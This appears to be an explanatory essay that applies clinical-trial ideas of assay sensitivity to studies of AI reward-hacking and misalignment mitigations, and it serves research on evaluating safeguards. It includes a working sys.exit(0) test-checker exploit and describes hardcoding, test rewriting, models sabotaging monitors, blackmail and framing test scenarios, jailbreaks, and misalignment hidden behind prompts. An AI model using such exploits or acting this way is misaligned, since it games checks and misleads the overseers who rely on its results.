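# Assay sensitivity in studies of reward-hacking and misalignment mitigations

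## Reward hacking, misalignment and the studies that test remedies

Assay sensitivity, a term from clinical trials, is a study's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Studies that test AI safety mitigations need it too. A mitigation is any change developers make to a model's training, data, prompts or deployment to prevent or reduce a failure, here mainly reward hacking or misalignment. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. It is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend.

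In a hypothetical case, a lab worries that its next coding model will sabotage the software that monitors it. The lab adds a safeguard to the training, then runs 100 tests that each give the trained model a chance to disable the monitor. It sees no sabotage and says that the safeguard worked.

Perhaps without the safeguard the model would have disabled the monitor in 30 of the 100 tests, and the safeguard removed whatever would have led to that.

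But the lab would have seen the same clean result with no safeguard if the model was never going to sabotage anything. A clean result is also likely if sabotage is rare. A model that commits sabotage in one test out of 500, on average, will get through 100 tests without any sabotage about 82 percent of the time.

Alternatively, the tests may have been unable to catch the sabotage. The lab may have read only the model's final message when the damage was in a configuration file, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well until the tests ended. In either case, a model that disables its monitor every week in real use could still score zero.

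A count of zero is consistent with all of these explanations. Running more tests of the same kind helps only a little. A thousand clean tests would make a failure rate of one in 500 fairly unlikely, but they would not show that the safeguard caused the result, or reveal failures in situations the tests don't cover. Real mitigation studies are more complicated than this example, and following them requires knowing how labs train coding models and how that training goes wrong.

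### Training against automatic tests

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further. For coding, they rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming problem, and an automatic checker runs the attempt against a set of tests and returns a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used the GRPO algorithm, which has the model write several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of its group. Once every attempt in a group earns the same reward, there is no difference to reinforce and the model stops changing.

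The reward is usually crude. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents have to keep building on their own earlier code, an agent earns 1 for a step if its code passes every check and 0 otherwise. When the step calls for faster code, the reward is *r = c · v*, where *c* is 1 if the outputs are still correct, *v* is 1 if the speedup beats a threshold taken from a reference solution, and each is otherwise 0. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, combines two rewards, with a weight of 4 on passing the tests and a weight of 1 on setting out the reasoning in the required format.

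None of these numbers measures what the developer wants, which is working code. Passing tests is a proxy for it, as Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the point as a small formula. Let *r\*(x, y)* be the true worth of output *y* as a response to prompt *x*, and let *r̃(x, y)* be the reward that the training uses in its place. The gap between them is

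Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves the model towards outputs with a high *r̃* and a worse *r\**. Better tests narrow the gap between the two, but *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward will stay adequate permanently, because today's coding agents produce complicated solutions easily and checking those solutions reliably has become harder than producing them.

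One of the simplest hacks takes three lines of Python. A checker may run the model's code together with assertions, statements that stop the program with an error if they are false. Such a checker counts the attempt as a pass if the program ends without an error. Suppose the problem is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the model submits the first three lines below. The last line is the checker's.

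```python
def add(a, b):
    import sys
    sys.exit(0)

assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

The assertion calls `add`, which ends the whole program before the result can be compared with 5. The exit code is 0, which by convention means that a program finished without errors, so the checker records a clean exit and the attempt earns full reward without adding anything. The same trick works on any problem with this kind of checker, and once the model finds it, reinforcement learning will keep rewarding it across the whole problem set.

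Jose and Stastny left this hack open in their training environment. They also left open hardcoding, in which the code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. An agent with wider access to a computer can also rewrite the tests, which Wang and colleagues class as an attack on the environment.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a reason not to attribute all this to misunderstanding. METR, an independent evaluator, caught models exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, and they showed that they could tell what users wanted. The behaviour also occurs outside toy problems. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

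### From cheating to broader misalignment

A model that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance to whoever wanted the code. Safety researchers also worry that the cheating may spread beyond coding tests.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that arises after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The term comes from an experiment, first described in 2025, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues finetuned a model (trained it further on additional data) to write insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In another example, from *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's researchers finetuned a model on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first suggestion was to rob a bank, although the finetuning had not involved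 crime.

Reward hacking is also a narrow kind of bad behaviour, so it might spread in the same way. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this in 2025, and Golechha and colleagues later rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. In such experiments reward hacking is both a failure in its own right and the suspected cause of a worse one, and a mitigation can target either. Patching the checker so that `sys.exit(0)` no longer earns a pass is meant to stop the hacking itself. Inoculation prompting, at least as researchers use it in reinforcement learning, lets the hacking continue but is meant to keep it from spreading into the model's general character.

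### Inoculation prompting and synthetic documents

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, or even asking for it, and then dropping the instruction when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain it with a harmless case. Suppose every answer in the training examples is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developers want the model to learn only the capitals. They put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example and remove it after training. They hope the model will then keep using capitals but write in Spanish only when instructed to.

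Asking for a behaviour during training makes it rarer later, and Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising. A model that is already likely to produce Spanish under that instruction needs little adjustment, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in other contexts.

An inoculation prompt for reward hacking can be worded in several ways, and the wording is part of the treatment. Jose and Stastny used two versions. In the milder one, they described the task as an unusual request whose only goal is to get past the grading script. In the stronger one, they asked the model to hack at every opportunity because this would expose weak spots in the training environment, and added that hacking is "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Published results conflict on how well inoculation prompting works.

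In synthetic document finetuning, researchers generate thousands of articles, papers and blog posts that all present some claim as true, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). To find out how deep the belief went, they also asked questions where the oven temperature matters only indirectly, such as what the maintenance budget for a bakery's equipment would be.

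In a mitigation study, the technique can help produce the failure or serve as the mitigation being tested. To help produce the failure, Golechha and colleagues wrote roughly 70,000 documents describing the hacks that their environment allowed, so that a model could learn the hacks without any hint in its prompt. Jose and Stastny tested the technique as a mitigation, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch vulnerabilities. One was an invented magazine piece titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". They aimed to inoculate the model against later training that the developer might not control.

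### The parts of a mitigation study

The usual study has an untreated arm and a treated arm. The untreated arm consists of models, or training runs, without the mitigation; the treated arm has the mitigation, and the researchers handle it in the same way otherwise. They put both arms through one evaluation and take the difference:

effect = failure rate in the untreated arm − failure rate in the treated arm.

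In Jose and Stastny's inoculation experiment, every run trains Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same 103 coding problems. The researchers altered the problems' tests to be wrong, so honest solutions fail and the model has to hack to get a reward. In every run, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) describes the two available hacks. The treated arm also gets the inoculation text. A third arm trains on a patched version of the environment where the hacks do not work, which shows how misaligned the model looks after similar training in which it never learned to hack. Comparing this arm with the untreated one shows how much misalignment there was for the inoculation to remove.

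Other studies use different comparisons, which determine what questions they can answer. Betley and colleagues compared models finetuned on insecure code with models finetuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecurity from the effect of finetuning on code in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, added arms with irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to write any C#, to check whether any change of prompt between training and testing would have the same effect. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compared inoculated models with the original GPT-4.1 and with models finetuned on secure code. That comparison can reveal misalignment that remains after inoculation, but measuring how much inoculation removed also requires models finetuned on the insecure code without inoculation.

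Each arm should contain several complete training runs, because chance affects which attempts a model writes, and therefore which hacks it finds and when. Each run has a seed, the random starting number that makes otherwise identical runs differ. Golechha and colleagues used two seeds per model in their synthetic-document experiments, Jose and Stastny used four or five per condition, Wichers and colleagues used at least five in most experiments, and the inoculated arm in *Conditional misalignment* had eight.

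Hundreds of answers from one model cannot substitute for more runs, because they are evidence about that model and give little information about what the same recipe would produce on another seed. Jose and Stastny therefore also analysed their results with the run as the unit, using a permutation test. If the mitigation did nothing, the labels "treated" and "untreated" would be arbitrary, so the test calculates what share of all possible relabellings would give a difference at least as large as the real one. Nine runs can be split into a group of five and a group of four in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With two runs in each arm there are only six ways, two of them equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below one third however large the difference.

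A program can sometimes score the evaluation. Wichers and colleagues showed their model one test per problem, hid two others, and counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed the hidden ones. Deception and malice are harder to count, so researchers commonly use a second language model as a judge. Betley and colleagues asked their models open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. They used a similar judge to filter out incoherent answers. Such judges make mistakes. Golechha and colleagues revised the evaluations they had taken from Anthropic because these had counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misalignment.

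Jose and Stastny combined ten scores into one. Eight come from conversations in which an AI auditor steers the model under test through 101 scenarios and a judge rates the transcripts for behaviors such as unprompted deception. The other two come from staged situations, each run 100 times. In one, the model learns that a system able to detect misalignment will soon be deployed, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In the other, an AI trading assistant stands to gain influence if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking securities rules, and it is able to fabricate the violation. The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten, so a mitigation that cut the rate at which the assistant framed a manager by 40 percentage points and changed nothing else would move the overall score by only four points.

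The hypothetical lab evaluated models trained with the safeguard but had no untreated models to compare them with. Suppose it had also trained several models without the safeguard, and these had disabled the monitor in about 30 of every 100 tests, while several models with the safeguard never did. This would have shown that the failure occurs and that the tests can detect it, and it would have been good evidence that the safeguard prevented it. If the untreated models had never disabled the monitor either, the lab would still not know whether its models were harmless or its tests could not detect the failure.

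## Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Drug regulators faced the hypothetical lab's problem long before AI developers did. When a new drug does no better than a placebo (a dummy treatment that looks the same), the drug may be ineffective, or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect. The International Conference on Harmonisation, which aligns drug-testing rules across the European Union, Japan and the United States, completed the standard guidance on this problem, E10, in July 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in 2001 as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*.

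E10 defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish a better treatment from a worse one. Because this is a property of the trial, one trial of a drug can have assay sensitivity while another trial of the same drug lacks it.

In a superiority trial, researchers try to show that a treatment beats a control, which may be a placebo, no treatment, a lower dose or another drug. If they succeed, they have also shown that the trial had assay sensitivity, because it detected a difference. If they find no difference, either the treatment did not work or the trial could not have distinguished a working treatment from the control. A lack of assay sensitivity in a superiority trial can therefore lead to the rejection of an effective drug, but not to the approval of an ineffective one. It is more dangerous in trials where researchers hope to find no difference.

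### Non-inferiority trials and the margin

Researchers cannot always use a placebo. E10 treats placebos as generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. Going without treatment can seriously harm patients in other cases too. Hey (2011), in *Meta-heuristic Strategies in Scientific Judgment*, cites a nine-month trial in chronic schizophrenia in which 66 percent of the placebo group relapsed, compared with 8 percent of the treated group. Researchers can instead compare the new drug with an active control, a drug already supported by good evidence, to show that the new one is about as good.

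No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers instead try to rule out that the new drug is worse than the known one by more than a margin they choose beforehand. They calculate a confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, and the new drug passes if no difference in that range makes it worse by the margin or more.

Suppose that in earlier trials a known antidepressant raised the share of patients who recovered within eight weeks by at least 15 percentage points over placebo. Researchers choose a margin of 10 points and give the known drug to 400 patients and a new drug to another 400. In this trial, 240 patients (60 percent) recover on the known drug and 238 (59.5 percent) recover on the new one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in the new drug's favour to about 7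 points in the known drug's favour. The new drug passes because 7 points is within the 10-point margin.

Now suppose that 60 percent of these patients would have recovered within eight weeks whatever they took, and that neither drug helped. The data are the same and the new drug still passes, but a sugar pill in its place would probably have passed too.

To see where the reasoning broke down, let *K*, *N* and *P* be the recovery rates on the known drug, the new drug and a placebo under the conditions of this trial. The new drug's real benefit is

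*N* − *P* = (*K* − *P*) − (*K* − *N*).

The trial puts *K* − *N* at 7 points or less, but it gives no information about *K* − *P* because nobody took a placebo. If *K* − *P* was 15 points, as in the past, the new drug beat placebo by at least 8 points. If *K* − *P* was zero this time, the new drug could be as much as 7 points worse than placebo.

For this reason, E10 does not allow a margin larger than the smallest effect that the known drug would reliably have over placebo in the planned trial. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, because a heart drug that saved a tenth as many lives as the existing drug would be better than nothing, but no hospital should switch to it.

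Many researchers have claimed that two treatments were equivalent without properly testing for equivalence. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 papers, published between 1992 and 1996, that made such claims. Only 23 percent had set a boundary for equivalence and tested against it. In 67 percent, the researchers had tested for a difference, failed to find one and declared the treatments equivalent. A quarter of the papers reported on 20 patients or fewer in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

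A mitigation study can have the same problem if it compares an established safeguard with a cheaper one without an untreated arm. The same reasoning applies to claims that a treatment does not cause a particular side effect.

### What can stand in for a placebo arm

Without a placebo arm, researchers have to estimate *K* − *P* from other evidence. E10 allows them to infer it from earlier trials if the inference meets two conditions.

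One basis for inferring assay sensitivity is historical evidence of sensitivity to drug effects. Similarly designed trials must have regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and ideally the drug chosen as the active control has reliably beaten placebo. Researchers can and should check this before starting a trial. Such evidence is easy to find for many infections, because far more patients recover on an effective antibiotic than recover untreated in the same few weeks. It is harder to find for depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies. E10 treats the standard drugs for these conditions as effective, but well-run trials often fail to show that they work, because patients on placebo improve a good deal or because the drugs' effects are small or variable. If placebo-controlled trials of the known drug more than occasionally fail to show an effect,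 and nobody can explain why, only a superiority result can show that a new drug works.

Historical evidence can also go out of date. Thrombolytics, which dissolve blood clots, save lives after a heart attack, so giving patients a placebo would be unethical. But hospitals now also use procedures that restore blood flow. These may have changed how much a thrombolytic adds, so the old trials no longer give a reliable margin. E10 says that new drugs may be very difficult to study in this situation.

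The other support is appropriate trial conduct, which researchers can judge fully only when the trial is over. The patients who actually enrolled, the other treatments they took and the way staff assessed them must resemble those of the earlier trials, and the work must be of high quality. E10 lists six problems that can shrink the difference between a good treatment and a poor one:

- Patients do not take the treatment as directed.
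- The patients who enrol respond poorly to drugs of this kind.
- Patients take other medicines that interfere with the drug or leave it less to improve.
- Patients tend to recover unaided, which leaves the drug no room to help.
- Careless diagnosis lets in patients who do not have the disease.
- Assessors know that every patient is on a possibly active drug, and lean towards recording improvement.

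Patients who lack the disease shrink the measured effect of a drug because their outcomes are the same in every arm. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30 to 50 percent among people who are ill. If half of those enrolled were never ill, and all of them count as recovered, the rates become 65 and 75 percent, and the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 10. Patients who would recover without treatment dilute the result in the same way. In a mitigation study, training runs have this effect if the model would not have learned to hack even without the mitigation.

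If the known drug in a trial, such as a familiar antibiotic, cures an unusually high or low share of patients, the trial probably differed from earlier ones in some way, even if its design and conduct look the same on paper.

### Why careless work can help a non-inferiority trial

A trial that compares the drug that raises recovery from 30 to 50 percent with placebo, using 100 patients in each arm, has about an 84 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If half the patients assigned to the drug never take it, the recovery rate in their arm falls to 40 percent, and the chance of a significant result falls to about 32 percent. Without a significant result, the company running the trial may lose approval for the drug, so it has a strong incentive to make sure patients take it.

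Suppose this drug is the known drug in a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 10 points, and the new drug is useless. In a well-run trial, the recovery rate is 20 points lower on the new drug, so it fails. If three quarters of the patients skip their pills, recovery on the known drug falls to 35 percent and the gap shrinks to 5 points. The useless drug will then probably pass if the trial is large enough.

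Some errors, such as imprecise measurement, hurt both kinds of trial. Imprecision scatters the results without pulling the two arms together, which widens the confidence interval and makes it harder to rule out the margin. Companies that run non-inferiority trials therefore have good reason to measure precisely, but less reason to prevent the errors that make two different treatments look alike. E10 notes that a company will still want a careful trial if it believes its new drug is better than the old one.

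### The three-arm trial

Researchers can measure *K* − *P* directly instead of estimating it from past trials. In a three-arm trial, they randomly assign patients to placebo, the known drug or the new drug. The known drug is a positive control, a case where the effect should be present, so it shows whether the trial can detect that effect. Comparing each drug with placebo gives four possible outcomes.

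| Known drug beats placebo? | New drug beats placebo? | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both drugs worked, and the trial can also compare them with each other. |
| Yes | No | The trial could detect a working drug, and the new one did not show an effect. This is a negative trial. |
| No | No | The trial could not pick out even the known drug. This is a failed trial, and it settles nothing about the new one. |
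| No | Yes | The new drug worked. The known drug may have had too low a dose, unsuitable patients or bad luck. |

In a trial that compares a new drug with both a placebo and a drug known to work, the result is negative if only the known drug beats placebo, and the trial has failed if neither drug does. Only a negative result counts against the new drug. Without the known drug, the two outcomes would look identical, since the new drug fails to beat placebo in both. Without the placebo, a failed trial could be mistaken for a success, since the new drug did as well as the known one.

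If the known drug beats placebo and the new drug does not, the new drug might still work. The known drug's result shows that the trial could detect an effect of that size, but the trial could have missed an effect half as large. Researchers also shouldn't put much weight on which side of the significance threshold a result falls. Suppose the known drug beats placebo by 12 points with a p-value of 0.04, and the new drug beats placebo by 11 points with a p-value of 0.06. Only the known drug's result is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but the trial gives almost no reason to think the new drug is worse.

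### How often antidepressants fail to beat placebo

Temple and Ellenberg (2000) made antidepressants the standard example in *Placebo-controlled trials and active-control trials in the evaluation of new treatments*. They cited six three-arm trials that compared the antidepressant nomifensine with both imipramine, an established drug, and placebo. As Hey recounts, patients did about equally well on the two drugs in all six trials, and neither drug significantly beat placebo in any of them. Without the placebo arms, the trials would have looked like six confirmations that nomifensine works.

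Hey objects that the trials were too small. Their statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect, was between 0.09 and 0.40 when calculated afterwards, far below the usual target of 0.80 or 0.90. Hey describes these figures as the power to detect the difference that the trial happened to observe. If so, they are weaker evidence than they seem, because any result that misses significance at the usual 5 percent level has an observed power of less than about one half. And if the trials were too small, that supports Temple and Ellenberg, because a trial that is too small to detect a working drug lacks assay sensitivity.

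The FDA's files give a broader picture, since companies seeking approval must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, including those they never publish. In a published debate, *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* (Stang, Hense and colleagues, 2005), Erick Turner and Martin Tramèr present figures from 51 trials of nine antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2000. The drug was not significantly better than placebo in 47 of the 92 treatment arms (51 percent) in which patients received an approved dose.

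The same files contained 12 trials in which a new antidepressant outperformed an older one, but in four of them neither drug beat placebo. Without the placebo comparison, those four would have looked like good evidence for the new drug. The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. Ondansetron, an established anti-nausea drug, did no better than placebo in 19 of 52 comparisons.

Later counts gave similar results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (De Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) assembled 105 antidepressant trials from FDA records, 53 of which the agency had judged positive. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that 15 of 30 trials of four newer drugs were positive.

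Random assignment of patients to arms is enough to produce a record close to 15 out of 30, so the record doesn't show that half of these trials were badly run or that the drugs work half of the time. Turner and colleagues pooled the trials of the newer drugs and found an effect size of 0.24, which means that the average patient on the drug improved more than the average patient on placebo by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 150 patients in each arm, a common size in these trials, a drug with exactly that effect would reach significance about 55 percent of the time. To reach significance 80 percent of the time, researchers would need about 270 patients in each arm.

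Assay sensitivity is a matter of degree and depends on the size of the effect. A trial that would almost never miss a large effect may detect a small one only half the time. In the 2005 debate, Stang and colleagues made a related criticism of Turner and Tramèr's figures. They called counting significant trials "bullet counting" and argued that pooled analyses that allow for differences in design give better evidence of whether a drug works.

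The FDA's verdicts also don't clearly distinguish failed trials from negative ones. Turner and colleagues list all 15 unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs as negative. Seven of these included an established antidepressant as well as placebo, so the established drug's results can show whether the trial was able to detect a working treatment. The other eight had no established drug, so their results alone can't show whether the new drug was ineffective or the trial was unable to detect its effect.

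The historical evidence looked much better in medical journals. De Vries and colleagues found that companies published only 25 of the 52 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, and that ten of those 25 appeared as positive after the authors left out or swapped outcomes. Authors put a favourable spin on most of the others. The reports of only four of the 77 published trials stated plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo. A researcher who set a non-inferiority margin from that literature would have greatly overestimated how dependable the known drug was. Reporting has since improved. According to Turner and colleagues, companies accurately reported 47 percent of the unsuccessful trials of newer drugs, compared with 11 percent for older drugs.

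Part of the difficulty is that many patients improve on placebo. *A Model of Placebo Response in Antidepressant Clinical Trials* reports average response rates in adults of 31 percent on placebo and 50 percent on medication, and several of its explanations for the placebo response match problems on E10's list. Trials admit only patients whose depression score exceeds a threshold, and investigators with a financial incentive to recruit may raise scores, which lets in people who are less ill than they appear. Some patients also qualify because they were measured on an unusually bad day, and their scores fall at the next visit without any treatment. Frequent appointments with attentive staff also seem to reduce symptoms. Over four weeks, placebo patients who came in every week improved by 4.2 points on a standard depression scale, while those with two fewer visits improved by 2.5.

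Researchers disagree about whether this problem is getting worse. *A Model of Placebo Response in Antidepressant Clinical Trials* reports that placebo response rose by 7 percent per decade over 30 years and identifies it as a cause of failed trials. Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Does the rising placebo response impact antihypertensive clinical trial outcomes?*, accept that placebo response rose in antidepressant trials but note that the trials' success rate did not fall as expected. *Placebo and nocebo effects of pharmacotherapy for obsessive–compulsive related disorders* cites an analysis of antidepressant trials that found no further rise after 1991.

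Leaving out the placebo arm may change how patients respond. *A Model of Placebo Response in Antidepressant Clinical Trials* describes an analysis of 90 antidepressant trials. Among medicated patients, 52 percent responded in trials that compared one drug with placebo, and 65 percent responded in trials that compared two drugs, where every patient knew they would get a real one. A comparison across separate trials cannot prove that expectation caused the difference. If it did, a non-inferiority trial can never fully match the placebo-controlled trials from which it takes *K* − *P*.

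### Are placebo-controlled trials really superior?

Temple and Ellenberg used this evidence to defend placebo controls even where an effective treatment exists. In *The debate over placebo controls continues*, Temple, an FDA official, argued that placebo controls are always informative, while in many circumstances a non-inferiority trial is "simply not interpretable". The first claim is too strong even by E10's standards, because a two-arm trial in which the drug does not beat placebo may provide very little information.

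In *Questioning the methodologic superiority of 'placebo' over 'active' controlled trials* (2009), the philosopher Jeremy Howick rejects all three advantages that defenders claim for placebo-controlled trials: that they alone have assay sensitivity, that they measure a drug's absolute effect, and that they need fewer patients.

Howick points out that an active-controlled trial can be a superiority trial. If a new antidepressant beats an established one, the new drug works, even if the established one didn't help in that trial, as long as it did no harm. This is correct and consistent with E10. A placebo is therefore not the only way to show assay sensitivity, but the problem with non-inferiority trials remains. Howick replies that medicine needs non-inferiority trials less than companies suggest. Doctors already have dozens of antidepressants, and if the appeal of a new one is fewer side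 effects, researchers can test whether it is superior in that respect. However, superiority trials against a working drug usually need more patients than trials against placebo, because two working drugs usually differ less from each other than either does from placebo. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients.

Howick takes more seriously the objection that Temple and Ellenberg confuse a property of trials with a property of treatments. On this view, they assume that established antidepressants work and blame the trial whenever one fails to beat placebo, when the drug may be no better than placebo for those patients. Some evidence suggests that the most widely used class of antidepressants does little for mild to moderate depression. If imipramine really did nothing for the patients in the six nomifensine trials, those trials gave the right answer and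 should not be called "failed". But the objection does not support leaving out the placebo. Whether the trial or the old drug is at fault, matching the old drug is no evidence that the new one works, and only a placebo arm would have revealed the problem.

Howick also argues that placebo effects are too variable to serve as a fixed baseline. In trials of the ulcer drug cimetidine, the effect of placebo ranged from 10 to 90 percent of the drug's effect. *The elastic ruler* (Glackin, 2025) compares testing drugs against placebo to measuring with a ruler that stretches. This variability is a good reason not to assume that an effect size from one trial will hold in another. It matters less within a single randomised trial, because the same conditions apply to both arms, at least as long as patients do not know which treatment they are getting.

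Patients and staff in placebo-controlled trials may often find out who is taking the drug. Hey cites a review of 191 such trials, of which only 15 reported whether patients and staff had remained blinded, and in nine of those the blinding was imperfect. Patients who notice side effects may guess that they are taking the drug and feel more hopeful, while those who notice none may lose hope. The drug can then outperform placebo even if it has no effect of its own on the disease. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one in 40 ineffective drugs will also look significantly better than placebo by chance. A difference between the arms therefore demonstrates assay sensitivity only if researchers can rule out chance and bias, a condition that E10's wording leaves out. Hey developed this criticism in a doctoral thesis under Charles Weijer and later published a reassessment with him.

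Hey adds James Anderson's argument, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, that every experiment depends on assumptions it does not test. Temple and Ellenberg were therefore wrong to claim that a trial showing a drug is better than placebo needs no outside information. E10's weaker claim, that such a trial is as free of outside assumptions as a trial can be, still holds. Both kinds of trial depend on sound randomisation and honest measurement, but a non-inferiority trial must also assume that the known drug worked in that trial.

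Hey would reserve the term assay sensitivity for a judgement researchers make before a trial about whether its design could answer the question, and would treat what the trial showed as a separate matter. This would prevent researchers from using a lucky result as evidence that a bad trial had assay sensitivity. But a well-designed trial would still count as sensitive even if most of its patients did not take their pills. E10's definition fits that case better because it takes account of conduct as well as design.

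Whichever definition one prefers, Hey is right that no single trial settles much. The thesis recommends a series of trials with different designs, since a result that holds across all of them is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one. The antidepressant trials only partly meet this standard. Half of the 30 newer trials were unsuccessful, but the pooled effect in Turner and colleagues has a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30, well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. However, all 30 compared a drug with placebo under the same kind of concealment. If side effects revealed who was taking the drug in one trial, they could have done so in the rest, and pooling the results would not remove that bias.

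## What a claim of prevention has to establish

Researchers who report that a mitigation prevented a failure are making a claim about something that did not happen. The claim holds only if four premises are true:

1. The failure would have appeared in these conditions without the mitigation.
2. The evaluation would have registered it.
3. The treated and untreated arms differed in nothing else that matters.
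4. The mitigation prevented the failure, and did not just hide or postpone it.

A study has assay sensitivity for a failure if, without the mitigation, the failure would have appeared and the evaluation would have detected it. Even then, the result can be attributed to the wrong cause, or a failure that seems absent may only be hidden.

### A failure to prevent

A clean result is evidence of prevention only if untreated models would have behaved worse. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) shows how often they might have behaved just as well. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Companies can run these models faster by using fewer experts, and the researchers suspected that this weakens the models' refusals.

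One study put 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, and ran nine mixture-of-experts models with about two thirds of their usual experts. Compliance rose significantly on only three models. On Qwen1.5-MoE it rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent, while two other models became safer. The study's remedy runs all the experts for the prompt and the first few words of the answer. It brought the three affected models back to within about 2 percentage points of their original rates. On a model whose refusals had not weakened, a remedy that did nothing would have appeared to work just as well.

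To show that a mitigation prevented a failure, researchers need untreated models that fail in the same conditions, preferably across several training runs. These models also serve as a positive control. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses that term for its untreated arm, models finetuned on harmful data, such as bad medical advice, without an inoculation prompt.

### An evaluation that would notice

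Developers usually rely on accuracy benchmarks to check methods that use fewer experts. In experiments by Potraghloo and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points for the three models whose refusals had weakened, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen almost no damage.

Poor scoring can undermine a study even if it asks the right questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a language model as a judge and found that a simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Human checks can reveal such errors. For Potraghloo and colleagues, two people labelled 587 responses without knowing which condition each came from. Their labels confirmed that harmful compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE rose, but by 13.6 points rather than the 18.4 points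 found under the automatic judge's scoring.

When untreated models visibly fail, the evaluation can detect the failure in those models, but treated models may fail differently. If a mitigation teaches a model to leave its sabotage out of its final message, a judge who reads only final messages will miss sabotage in treated models that they would catch in untreated ones.

### Arms that differ in one thing

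Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to misbehave, but it also makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts. That difference alone might lower the measured failure rate.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." When the training data was insecure code, one of these prompts significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training with one bland system prompt and testing with another also reduced it. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt so that no fixed phrase marked the training data, the benefit of inoculation disappeared. They attribute these results to conditionalization, in which a model learns to show a behaviour mainly when some feature of the training prompts is present.

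The pattern was not uniform. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts increased both traits. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, which is evidence that the content of an inoculation prompt matters.

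How serious this objection is depends on the claim. Researchers who say only that adding a certain sentence during training lowered the failure rate on a certain test can be right whatever the mechanism. To show that the rate fell because the sentence gave the model permission, they need a placebo prompt. Developers also need to know the mechanism to predict what will happen when a user's prompt resembles the training prompts.

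### Prevented, hidden or postponed

The mitigated models in *Conditional misalignment* often appeared aligned until the researchers changed the prompt. GPT-4o models finetuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers told the models to write their answers as a Python string, the rate for the 90 percent mixture rose to 25 percent.

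A mitigation can leave a hidden failure that is worse than the original. In another experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, then asked it for its name. Without inoculation, it identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of responses. When the system prompt was empty, inoculation almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, those models called themselves Hitler nearly every time.

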